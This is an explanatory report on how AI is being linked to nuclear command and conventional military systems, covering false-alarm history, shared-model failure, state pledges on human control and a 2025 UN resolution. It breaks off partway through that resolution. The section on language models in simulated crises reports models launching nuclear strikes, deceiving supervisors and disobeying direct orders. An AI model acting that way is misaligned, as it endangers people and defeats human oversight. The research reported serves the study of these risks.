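# Treaties to keep AI from being tightly coupled with nuclear and other military systems

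## What does it mean for AI to be tightly coupled with other military systems?

Nuclear-armed states command their nuclear forces through a network of satellites, radars, computers, radio links and people. They are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this network, and adding it faster to the conventional military systems around it. Some governments and researchers want international limits on how closely states may connect AI to these systems, so that a mistake in one machine cannot lead to the use of force before a person has time to stop it. No treaty sets such limits, though most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that a human will decide on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, records no active talks among the major nuclear powers on turning this promise into rules.

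Arms control is diplomacy in which states, including enemies, agree to limit how they develop, test, deploy or use certain weapons. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it works where the limit leaves both sides better off. Verification is how each side checks that the other is complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes steps such as crisis hotlines and launch notifications as less formal than arms control and aimed at preventing accidental or inadvertent nuclear war.

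### From the sensor to the weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the patchwork of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. He adds that far more non-nuclear sensors and networks feed into those systems, or could.

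AI could be used at several stages of the response to a missile launch. The first is sensing, when infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor and ground radars later detect the missile itself. AI could clean up this data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The second stage is assessment, when officers work out whether the signal is real and what it means. A model could compare the infrared signature with those of known missiles. The third is advice, when commanders present options to the leader. AI could draw up and compare possible responses, a use that *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) lists among those that states find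 especially attractive.

The decision to strike belongs to the head of state or a small group. Software could in principle authorise a strike by itself, for example if leaders stop responding, and pledges of human control are meant to rule this out. In the transmission stage, coded messages carry the order to submarines, bomber bases and missile crews, and AI could watch those networks for intruders. Execution covers the launch and the flight to the target, where AI could adjust the guidance. The whole sequence might take weeks in a slow crisis, but a state that plans to fire before incoming missiles land, a posture called launch on warning, may have minutes.

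States have used AI techniques in NC3 since the Cold War for tasks including planning the logistics of launch orders and targeting and guiding missiles (Saltini, 2023, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*). Those early systems were rule-based programs. Engineers wrote the rules, and anyone with access could look up afterwards which rule the program had applied. Deep learning models, which are behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, extract their own patterns from training data and store them in up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Engineers mostly cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. The debate about AI in NC3 is largely about deep learning.

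### Coupling, complexity and entanglement

The American sociologist Charles Perrow established the term "tight coupling" in safety research with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which tried to explain why carefully run nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft kept having disasters that nobody had foreseen. Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is no slack or buffer between them, so what happens in one directly affects the other. The process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and there is usually only one way to reach the goal. Operators have little room to improvise, so whatever buffers exist are those designers planned beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, make substitutions or go back.

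Perrow paired this with a separate property, interactive complexity. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom hurt anyone. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in such systems because several small failures will eventually combine in a way no one anticipated, and faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each adds more parts that can interact.

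AI can make a system more tightly coupled and more complex at the same time. Its speed uses up slack, and the opacity of deep learning adds interactions that operators cannot follow. Shanahan, a retired general, expects small errors to have disproportionate effects once several models are built into connected platforms and decision aids. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines, which grows under stress and time pressure. A person between two machines therefore provides slack only if they have the time and the grounds to disagree with the first machine.

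A different problem, entanglement, arises when nuclear and non-nuclear forces share command systems. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, analysed it in the article *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also help defend against missiles with conventional warheads. Some military communications satellites carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy fighting a purely conventional war therefore has a good military reason to attack these satellites. Their owner, having lost part of its nuclear warning or communications, may then conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

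That can happen without one machine triggering another. A satellite shared by nuclear and conventional forces is entangled, but it is only loosely coupled if people have plenty of time to read its messages. A sensor that serves only nuclear forces and automatically puts bombers on alert is tightly coupled but not entangled. The two problems also need different remedies. A firebreak, a deliberate barrier that stops an automated action in one system from setting off action in another, would loosen the coupling between the sensor and the bombers. It would not protect the satellite, which remains a target for as long as both forces use it. A treaty that limited only automatic links would therefore leave Acton's problem unsolved, and a treaty that separated nuclear from conventional hardware could still leave a fast and brittle chain of automated actions on the nuclear side.

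### Four ways in which AI joins systems together

The most common link is shared data. When several systems draw on the same sensor feed or database, a false entry reaches all of them, and an officer who sees the same track on three screens may mistake repetition for confirmation. The data may also be the output of another model. Shanahan worries that text-generating AI that analysts use for some non-nuclear purpose could produce material that ends up in nuclear planning, sometimes with no label showing its source. The article therefore recommends that national security leaders require disclosure whenever such tools contribute to assessments behind nuclear options.

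A shared model is harder to notice, because two offices with separate data and separate staff may still run copies of the same model, with the same blind spots. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a component or a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. If one error in ten instead comes from a fault in a model that both use, they will be wrong together on about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. (With error rate p and shared fraction β, the joint rate is roughly βp + [(1−β)p]².) American early warning looks for agreement between two physically different sensors, infrared satellites and radar. Using a single model to interpret both would remove some of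 the protection against false alarms that this check provides.

Systems that share neither data nor a model may still share a network. Congestion, a bad software update or an intruder can then spread from one system to another. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, make this route more important because an agent with access to two systems connects them.

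In the tightest of the four links, the model's output goes to another machine as a command and triggers action. With the other three, a person usually has a chance to catch a bad output before it does harm.

The usual terms for human control mainly describe this last link. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person authorises it. The Arms Control Association cites the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, under which an operator must select and authorise the specific targets. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but a supervisor can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when the system selects and acts with no one authorising or supervising it. A president who personally orders a strike is fully in the loop, even if shared data, a shared model and a shared network have all fed the same error into the briefing.

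One can rank the possible links by how much time, and how many independent checks, stand between a model's output and an effect that is hard to undo. From loosest to tightest:

1. A planner uses a model offline, to write a war game or test a plan. Weeks may pass before the output matters, and other people rework it on the way.
2. A model monitors live equipment and tells technicians about a failing sensor or a network intrusion.
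3. A model filters or merges live sensor data, and thereby settles which tracks an officer sees.
4. A model recommends a response while the clock is running, and a person must approve it.
5. A model's output starts an action, such as raising an alert level, unless a supervisor stops it in time.
6. The output starts the action and nobody is in a position to stop it.

A human can be in the loop at each of the first four levels. The order of the levels is also only rough, because it leaves out the stakes. A filter that wrongly deletes a real missile (level 3) could do far more harm than a program that re-aims a camera without asking (level 6). According to Saltini, the risk depends on the combination of the model's properties, where a state installs it, and how much human control and redundancy surround it. A rule based on only one of these factors would misclassify many cases.

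### Connection as policy

The United States has adopted coupling as a goal, under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) describes JADC2 as a concept for connecting the sensors of all the military services. The U.S. Department of Defense's public *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) organizes the plan around the verbs "sense", "make sense" and "act". The plan's stated purpose is to make decisions faster than the enemy.

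All four kinds of link appear in those eight pages. The department wants a "data fabric" through which forces share information across all domains, command levels and security levels. It also wants machine-learning tools to speed up commanders' decisions, and a worldwide communications network to support all this. It expects these tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that superiors grant in advance and that take effect when a given event occurs. The department does not specify which decisions these permissions would cover, and nothing in the text applies the idea to nuclear release. Some of the plan would loosen coupling, since it also calls for eliminating single points of failure, for redundant communications, and for subordinate commanders who can carry on when the links are down.

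Connecting NC3 to JADC2 is the fourth of the strategy's five "lines of effort". The department covers it in one sentence, promising to collaborate and integrate with nuclear command "where appropriate". Breaking Defense (2022) found the brevity unsurprising, given how secret NC3 is. The sentence shows that the United States intends some integration, but not that any particular link exists or that AI would be used in it. Later evidence on progress is limited. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 recommendation by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that the department develop a framework for measuring the programme's progress. By then the department had expanded the programme to include allies, under the name Combined JADC2.

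Commanders have been more open about the move toward tighter coupling. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, argued that superiority in AI "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports both this remark and his insistence on a human decision in the loop. Acton had presented roughly the same integration as a danger. Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, expects the first country to master AI responsibly in sensing, planning and command to gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reported in August 2026. In the same speech, Correll asked for AI that preserves human judgment.

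### What is in use, and what is unknown

Public evidence suggests that the United States has some AI at the edges of NC3 and much more in neighbouring systems. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but called its indirect entry through neighbouring systems "all but certain". Nine months later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mentioned work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, though they judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI for cybersecurity is inside NC3 but outside the decision path, which puts it at the second level of the ranking above. American early warning is semi-automated, and human operators interpret the results. In September 2026, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced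 plans for technology to merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. If that technology reaches the warning centres, it will belong at the third level. Neither this project nor Northrop Grumman's false-track software is proof of a system in service.

Official statements focus on human control over decisions to use weapons. In May 2026 the United States told the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 called for humans to bear ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Russia's 2026 report to the treaty's members affirms "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field, as quoted in translation in Strategic Simplicity's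 *Messages from Moscow* (2026). The newsletter reports no known earlier Russian statement of this kind.

Governments may mean different things by "human control". In a working paper for the United Nations in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) said that each state decides what form human control takes, and that control need not be direct. Its list of acceptable methods includes limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration and area, as well as testing and a means of switching the system off. A weapon could meet that standard with nobody in the loop in the American sense. Russia also called talks on restrictions premature until states agree on what "AI" is.

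An outsider cannot learn from any of these statements which AI systems are used in NC3, at which step, or what happens if they fail. Most information about NC3 is secret, and Saltini found in 2023 that the little that is public mainly concerns the United States. In that study's confidential workshops, experts from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers agreed that all five see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show what China or Russia has installed.

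Governments themselves may not fully know how tightly AI is coupled with their own forces. Isabelle Williams reports in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that AI is already used for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, and she describes governments' understanding of the risks as limited. Shanahan suggests that leaders in a crisis might not realise AI has shaped the information they are seeing, and wants each state to map those influences now, including those that come through conventional systems.

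## How could tight coupling start or widen a war, and would looser links help?

A faulty sensor or bad software can start a nuclear war only if its error reaches someone who can order an attack before anyone catches it. The main argument for looser links is that tight coupling removes the pauses in which people catch errors. But some wars could start without any automatic link, and looser links would do little to prevent those.

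Shanahan (2026), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, argues that the worst danger may be AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true" and speeds up the decisions they base on it, rather than AI with authority over weapons.

### How a false warning reaches a leader

Suppose a satellite detects sunlight glinting off a cloud. A model labels the glint a missile, with 90% confidence. The next program draws a missile track on a map and drops the percentage, because the map has no place for it. Another program works out which cities and bases the missile could hit. An officer sees the track and the list of targets and tells the president's advisers that a missile is coming. Every program has worked as designed, but neither the officer nor the advisers know that the model was only 90% confident.

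An enemy might also cause the error. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that adversaries could use fake audio or video of leaders, or tailored disinformation, to distort the indicators that warn of an attack. Looser links would help in both cases. If the system sends the confidence figure and the raw image along with the track, and someone has to compare them with a second source before passing the warning on, that person has a good chance of catching the mistake.

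That comparison takes time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine arrives much sooner. Ground radars cannot confirm a satellite's report until the missile rises above their horizon, so a leader who decides before then relies on one kind of sensor. Software that cut three minutes from the assessment could give the leader three more minutes to think. It could also tempt commanders to plan for a faster response, which would use up the time saved. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits.

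How much those minutes matter depends on a state's weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a state might launch them on warning. A state with submarines has less need to act on an uncertain signal because it can retaliate later. But if an enemy could use AI to find those submarines at sea, the state would have more reason to fire early, even with no link between the two sides' machines.

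An officer who has time to check may still defer to the machine. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, who is in the loop but knows only what the machine has supplied. Deference can also seem sensible when a system's error rate is low. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm in one case out of 1,000. If only one case in a million is a real attack, the system will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. An officer who has heard only the one-in-1,000 figure will trust the system far too much.

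### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Someone had loaded a training tape into a computer that was in live use. The same computer supplied the displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, so the matching displays there were not independent confirmation of an attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch. The Air Force later built a separate test centre so that nobody would have to run exercises on the live system.

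The second American alarm came from a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip failed and began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, the command posts' screens disagreed with one another, and NORAD's own sensors showed no missiles. Officers conferred by telephone and stood the crews down. The fault returned three days later, and engineers then changed the test messages and added an error check.

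The Soviet alarm was harder to dismiss. On 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could not quickly check the report against another source, because Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles that far away. He reported a false alarm anyway, and the radars never detected a missile. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system, though he also put his chances of being right at about even.

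In both American cases, the safeguard was a route to the sensors that bypassed the broken part. In the Soviet case, it was a person between the computer and the leadership who was free to doubt the computer. A direct link from the satellite system to the leadership would have removed that safeguard.

Lin uses the 1979 alarm to argue against having AI make the assessment. A realistic training tape contains all the data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that merged those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. That seems right if the AI got its data from the computer running the tape. An AI with its own connection to the satellites and radars could have noticed, as the officers did, that those sensors were detecting no attack.

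Historians cannot estimate from these alarms how often a safeguard would fail. There are only three cases, and they are available to study because they ended safely. The two American alarms also came when the superpowers were not in an acute crisis. If a war had already begun, the same officers might have found a Soviet attack much easier to believe.

### Two warnings that share a flaw

The 1979 check worked because the sensors did not depend on the faulty computer. An AI component shared by several warning channels would weaken this protection. In the earlier example, two warning systems were each wrong in one case out of 1,000. When a shared model caused a tenth of their errors, joint false alarms became 100 times as frequent.

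The AI might also make each channel more accurate. But even if it cut each channel's error rate to one in 5,000, joint false alarms would still occur about 20 times as often as with the original, independent pair.

| False-alarm rate of each channel | Portion of errors from the shared component | Both channels wrong together | Compared with the original pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 1 in 1,000,000 | the same |
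| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as often |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10% | about 1 in 50,000 | 20 times as often |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.5% | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about the same |
| 1 in 5,000 | none | 1 in 25,000,000 | 25 times less often |

Independent errors coincide so rarely that even a few shared errors outnumber those coincidences. If 10% of errors at a rate of 1/5,000 are shared, they alone produce joint false alarms at a rate of 1/50,000. The more accurate channels would match the original pair's joint false alarm rate only if the shared portion fell to about 0.5%. As the last row of the table shows, if AI improved each channel and the two had no errors in common, joint false alarms would become much rarer than before. The calculation therefore supports using different models, trained on different data, in the two channels, rather than keeping AI out of both.

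The result depends heavily on assuming that the original channels were fully independent. Real channels share power supplies, networks, staff and procedures, and in 1979 several command posts shared a computer. If the original channels already had 1% of their errors in common, they would both fail about once in 90,000 cases, and the AI-assisted pair would fail together less than twice as often. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows the true share of common errors for any warning system.

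The model also leaves out missed attacks. Suppose each channel misses one real attack in 100. A state that believes a warning only when both channels agree will then fail to confirm about one attack in 50. A government that fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm might accept more joint false alarms if AI reduced its misses. The model also treats errors as random, but an attacker who discovered the shared flaw could trigger it deliberately when it would do the most harm. Finally, a joint false alarm does not necessarily start a war, and the model leaves out how officers and leaders would respond to one.

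### Escalation with no false alarm

War can also spread to nuclear weapons even when every sensor is working properly. Lin considers nuclear war much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin without one, and gives an example with no AI in nuclear command. One state authorises an AI to attack satellites that provide targeting data for the other side's conventional weapons. Acton warned that if such satellites also support nuclear forces, their owner may fear a nuclear strike. Its leaders might then disperse their mobile missiles and put bombers on alert to avoid losing them too. The attacker could see this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

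A cyber operation could have the same effect without damaging anything. An intruder who is only gathering intelligence on a shared network may leave much the same traces as one preparing to disable it, so the owner has to guess the intruder's purpose.

Requiring a human to approve attacks on satellites would slow the first of these chains and give someone time to ask what else the satellite does. But a person could order the same strike for the same military reason. Using separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces, or promising not to attack shared ones, would address the danger more directly. AI is already part of conventional operations. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, but they describe it supporting human staff, without the delegated authority in Lin's example.

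Escalation could be fastest if each side's machines reacted to the other's. For example, one state's software might detect unusual bomber flights that are part of an exercise and automatically raise the readiness of that state's forces. The other state's software might then detect the change and do the same. Even with both programs following their rules, the cycle could repeat several times before officials on either side had met to discuss it.

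Financial markets have had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. In one important futures contract, a five-second trading halt by the exchange's computers was enough to end the fall, and prices then began to recover. An exchange can impose a pause on all its traders, but nobody can impose one on two hostile armed forces. Each would have to build in its own pause and trust the other to do the same.

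### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has observed two automated militaries in a real crisis, so researchers have asked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play national leaders or their advisers.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model led eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to build up their forces even when the game began peacefully. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and the other two did so in about 0.2% of their actions or less.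 A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept. The models are now obsolete, and the version without safety training was never typical of products on sale.

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models in 14,400 simulations designed to make completing a task conflict with avoiding harm. Some models launched nuclear strikes or deceived their supervisors without being told to, and stronger reasoning often made this more likely. Catastrophic actions became far less common when a model needed a supervisor's permission, but some models disobeyed direct orders. The tests were meant to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict how often a model would fail in service. The results suggest that an instruction to ask permission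 is a weaker safeguard than a lock the software cannot open.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and all-out nuclear war occurred three times. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

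The rules explain some of this, because the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also had no human players for comparison, so the experiment cannot show that people would have behaved better under the same rules.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a final turn, after which a losing side had no more moves. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result does little to support the worry about shorter decision times. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

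Payne's games also offer some evidence on how automated opponents interpret each other's accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a harsher one. Only that side learned that the change was unintended, so its opponent couldn't tell the accident from deliberate escalation. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Some models planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them. Two of the three all-out wars began when GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule turned it into full nuclear war.

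Models responded very differently when asked for advice without a contest to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and some of the wording. It asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in doctrine.

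GPT-5.2 took part in both of these experiments and in a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons, launching them always won, and retaliation was impossible. GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games and in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Rates per run, per game and per answer are not strictly comparable, but the different units alone can't explain such a wide gap. The rules and framing strongly affect the result, and none of these numbers can serve as an estimate of what a model would do in a real crisis.

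For advice systems, the more useful finding is that models answer inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in an evenly balanced game when the prompt was in English and in 17% when it was in Japanese. An officer who consulted such a model once would not know that it might give the opposite answer next time. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but a model that answers consistently is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

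None of these experiments included a human who decided whether to follow the advice. None tested a system that an armed force had configured for its own use, or the kind of model that cleans up satellite data. The results are a reason for caution about models that recommend responses under time pressure. They provide very little evidence about AI in sensors, and almost none about whether looser links would prevent a war.

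### The case that AI makes nuclear forces safer

People made some of the mistakes in this history. A person loaded the training tape in 1979, and tired or frightened officers can misread a screen. Despite his warnings, Shanahan calls humans "highly fallible" and lists better early warning, more reliable weapons and better monitoring of arms control among the possible benefits of AI. The Soviet satellites failed to distinguish sunlight from a rocket flame, a kind of pattern-recognition problem that modern software often handles well.

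AI could also give leaders more time. Lin notes that it could resolve conflicting signals faster. If an AI had dismissed the 1983 alarm within seconds, Petrov would not have had to guess. Commanders might use the saved minutes for something else, but they could write plans that reserve them for the leader to think.

AI could also improve safeguards against unauthorised use. The Pentagon continually evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations, and Lin suggests that AI could flag cases for human review. It could help confirm the identity of someone entering a restricted area, for example from the way they walk. Lin considers it fairly safe to use AI to predict which parts of a missile are about to fail, since a mistake would usually cause only minor inconvenience.

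Separating systems also has drawbacks. Two sensors may each pick up a trace too faint to report, while a program that combines their data can recognise a missile. If the sensors work separately, the missile may go unreported. Shared networks also offer spare routes when an attack or a fault cuts one. A small network reserved for nuclear forces would be easier to isolate from errors elsewhere, but it might have fewer routes and could be easier to destroy. Shared satellites might also discourage attacks, because an enemy that struck one would risk a nuclear response. This deterrent effect depends on the enemy knowing what the satellite does and considering the risk before it attacks.

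Some strategists would even see tight coupling as an advantage. A threat to retaliate is more believable if the response does not depend on a leader who might lose their nerve. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But taking the decision away from a leader would also make an accident harder to stop.

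Many of these benefits do not need a fast automatic link. Maintenance forecasts, staff vetting and planning before a war all leave time for people to check the output, which Lin counts among the signs of a lower-risk use. Other signs are a clear way to tell whether the output was right and a system that can keep working if its AI fails. Maintenance forecasts can be checked within months against which parts actually broke.

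Live warning is the hard case because the same connection brings both the benefit of combining data and the danger of a shared error. Testing is also weakest there. No state has fired a nuclear missile at another, so developers have to rely on test launches, ordinary rocket flights and simulations. These let them measure how often a model mistakes sunlight for a missile, but not how well it would recognise a real attack by an enemy trying to deceive it.

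## What have nuclear-armed states promised, and what do they refuse?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions on nuclear use, or that they support the principle. The Arms Control Association, which collects such statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. The seven have been much less willing to accept rules about AI in the systems around those decisions. In December 2025, no nuclear-armed state voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

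### How far the promises reach

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and with China. Governments have largely acted on the recommendation about human authorization, but the Arms Control Association lists only one joint US statement with China and none with Russia.

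A promise about "the decision" does not cover the warning and advice that come before it or the launch procedures that follow, so it matters which steps each government named.

| Who, and when | What humans will control | Steps named |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information, execution |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Information, execution |
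| US and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US Congress, section 1638, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Decision |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | None in particular |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
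| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Information, execution |
| Russian report to the same members, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | None in particular |

The broadest promise is the one the United States, the United Kingdom and France made together in August 2022. It covers "informing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, which includes warning, assessment and advice, where AI is most likely to be used. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on which actions those are. It also requires only "human control and involvement", and a supervisor who can stop an automatic action might be enough. The American nuclear posture review two months later was stricter, requiring a human "in the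 loop" for the same actions.

The 2026 American report repeats the commitment to keep a human in the loop and adds "in all cases", but drops the phrase about all critical actions. The new wording could be stronger, since the promise no longer depends on what counts as critical, or weaker, if one person somewhere in the process is enough to satisfy it.

Congress wrote a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in executing the president's decisions. The principle does not cover the information that goes into those decisions. A new administration can replace a posture review on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal the statute. However, the section only states a policy, and the word "should" leaves officials a lot of discretion.

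The sentence that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 is the narrowest of these promises and does not cover warning, advice or launch procedures. It is probably the most important politically, because two rivals made it together. China's white paper a year later was broader, but did not specify which weapons systems are "relevant". Pakistan's support for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is about as narrow as the Biden–Xi sentence. However, Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers also endorsed the 2024 *Blueprint for Action* from the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea. The *Blueprint* repeats the wider language about informing and executing that decision.

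Russia's report is the vaguest. It promises strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders, but a "decisive" human role still allows machines to do a great deal. Britain was unusually candid about this. Its defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which reserved the right to use AI in those systems.

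Even the strictest of these promises, to keep a human in the loop, rules out only the two tightest of the six links ranked earlier. None of the promises sets a minimum decision time, requires an independent check, or stops two warning channels from relying on the same model.

### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 to get the subject onto the UN's agenda. A UN General Assembly record lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its partners on the draft. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico presented the draft to the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament, and stressed that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process.

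The committee approved the draft at the end of October. The full UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

In the preamble to *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly reaffirms that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee that they are never used. It recalls that its 1978 special session called for proposals to prevent nuclear war, and it describes steps to reduce risk as urgent but no substitute for disarmament. It also notes that states are bringing AI into a wide range of military systems.

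In the fifth paragraph, which comes closest to the problem of tight coupling, the Assembly warns that AI-driven decision-making in NC3 could weaken human oversight, distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have to respond. The sixth covers technical failures, including malfunctions, intrusion, biased training data and "hallucinations", the false but plausible statements that language models sometimes produce.

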